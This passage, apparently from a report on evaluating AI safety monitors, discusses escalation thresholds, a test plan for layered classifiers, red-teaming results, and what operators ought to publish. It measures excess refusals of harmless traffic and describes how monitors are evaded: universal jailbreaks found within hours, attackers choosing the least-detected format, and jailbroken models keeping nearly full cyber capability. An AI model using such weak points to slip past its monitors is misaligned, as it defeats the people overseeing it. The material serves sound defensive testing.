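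Operators can easily mistake the third failure for an improvement. If the 5.5% escalation rate in the earlier example fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 4%. The system would use less computing and refuse fewer requests, and no log would show an error. Operators should therefore investigate a fall in the escalation rate as seriously as a rise. With a million exchanges, chance alone rarely moves a rate of 5.5% by more than 0.05 percentage points. A larger change means that the users, the model or the monitor has changed.

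One response is to escalate a fixed share of traffic, such as the 5.5% with the highest scores, instead of everything above a fixed score. This works if all the scores have shifted but harmful exchanges still rank highest. It doesn't help with the first failure, where the ranking is no longer reliable. A fixed share also sends too little to the second stage during a wave of attacks. It is safer to escalate any exchange that scores above the fixed score or falls in the top share.

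Neither rule catches a harmful exchange with a very low score. To catch these, the operator can escalate inputs regardless of score if they look unlike the data used to set the threshold, for example because they are very long, in a rare language or in an unusual format. This sends more false alarms to the second stage, and the operator has to test the system to find out how many. When setting thresholds, the builder should measure recall separately for each format and pay most attention to the format with the lowest recall, because attackers can choose which format to use.

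### A test plan

The order matters because each test makes the next one easier to interpret.

1. **Test each stage alone.** Use the threshold planned for deployment, and hold out whole categories of harm and whole formats. The test cases should follow the operator's own policy. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of cases from two public tests of dangerous biology knowledge, but 100% of those from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public tests, because they leave out the most dangerous questions. A low score there is weak evidence of a gap, and a high score might even be a sign of excessive blocking.

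2. **Run every stage on the same inputs.** This shows which misses the stages share. The builder should also record what the model did without any monitor. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses three labels for this: the model complied, refused, or deflected by engaging without giving usable help. Claude Opus 5 did the labelling, a second model tried the answers it had declined to label, and people labelled the rest. Simply dropping those answers could remove some of the most harmful ones from the test.

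3. **Let testers who know the design attack the assembled stack.** Results for the separate stages tend to overstate the protection of the whole. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave outside testers the reasoning of its safety reasoner and live classifier labels, which real attackers wouldn't have. The UK AI Security Institute also got the exact wording of the policy. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. This is a harder test than most attackers could mount, but it gives a better idea of what would remain if details of the design leaked.

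4. **Send harmless traffic through the whole stack.** The sample has to be large. When Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, they had tested 5,000 conversations, so the figure corresponds to 19 extra refusals. At the 0.05% of Anthropic's later system, the same sample would contain two or three. People should read the refused conversations to separate false alarms from correct refusals, and the test should include long documents, code and specialist work.

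5. **Run the stack on live traffic without letting it block.** Anthropic calls this a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues obtained their 5.5% escalation rate and 0.05% refusal rate this way, between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. A shadow run also reveals timeouts and overload, and it is a good time for the first audit of unescalated exchanges. Any existing safeguards should stay on. The run can't show how people react to being refused, because nobody is. Some harmless users will reword their requests and try again, and so will attackers.

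6. **Repeat the tests after any change.** That includes a new version of the model, a new threshold, a new policy and a new product. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks as well. The old jailbreaks show whether a repaired weakness has come back, but they say little about new ones.

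Automated attacks can search more widely than people in the third test. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It also checked whether a jailbroken model was still useful to an attacker. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks in the cybersecurity test CyberGym under the best jailbreak, compared with 83.6% normally, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% applies to that one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes.

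A better test of a repair uses attacks that came after the ones it was built on. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A repaired stack therefore needs to repeat the harmless-traffic test, even if the repair is urgent.

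Some repairs don't work. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that in 87 of 100 cases where a safety classifier needed repair, it eventually passed a check on held-out labels. The other 13 failed no matter how many labels the researchers added, so an operator needs a fallback, such as returning to the previous model. A narrow pass may also be luck, because eight results changed between two versions of the experiment when the researchers drew a different sample of labels.

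Similarly, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn that once a builder has used an audit's misses to retrain a monitor or move a threshold, the same labels can't be used to certify the result. The monitor has in effect been fitted to those labels, so the next audit needs a fresh sample.

For a new model, the operator can do part of this work before launch. OpenAI takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and counts how many of the new answers break its rules. When it tried this with a model already in use, the predicted rates of rule-breaking typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI uses the method to predict the model's behaviour, but an operator could also run the rewritten conversations through the monitors to see how the monitors' scores shift.

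### What to publish

A percentage is hard to judge without the count behind it. OpenAI reports a recall of 94.8% for its biology safeguards but not the number of test cases. With 200 cases, the true recall on such cases could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, and with 2,000, from about 94% to 96%. The figures below would let an outsider judge a stack.

| Figure | What should go with it | Example |
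|---|---|---|
| Recall of the whole stack | Number of cases, 95% interval and false-positive rate at the same thresholds, for each type of harm | 94.8% of 2,000 cases, or about 94% to 96% |
| Harmless exchanges refused | Number tested, and who decided that they were harmless | 19 of 5,000, or about 0.23% to 0.59% |
| Misses in unescalated traffic | Escalation rate, sample size, harmful cases found and reviewers' estimated sensitivity | None in 3,000, so up to 945 in 945,000 |
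| Misses shared by all stages | The count and the number of cases that every stage read | None in 1,000, so up to 0.3% |
| Results of red-teaming | Hours, number of attempts, what the testers knew, and what counted as success | One serious weakness in 1,736 hours |
| Reliability | Text shown before a flag, timeouts and downtime, including the worst cases | Median and 99th percentile, for each product |

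In the red-teaming example, Cunningham and colleagues reported one high-risk vulnerability in their production system in 1,736 hours of testing, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 310 hours. The time it takes to find a weakness is also worth publishing, but it varies a lot. Four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's older design took 27 hours on average to find. The only one against the newer exchange classifier took 100 hours, but a single case can't show that this design usually takes longer to break.

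Operators should also publish their targets before they collect the results. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not require them to declare a target in advance. Without a declared target, no one can tell from a platform's own records whether it fell short. Operators also have to specify the traffic and period a target covers, or they can later choose whichever month looks best.

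Details that could help attackers, such as exact thresholds and the full policy wording, should stay private. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, which summarizes an internal report, leaves out information of this kind. Error rates, sample sizes and intervals mostly don't need to be private. Where one of these figures is sensitive, the operator can let an outside tester check it and publish the tester's conclusion.
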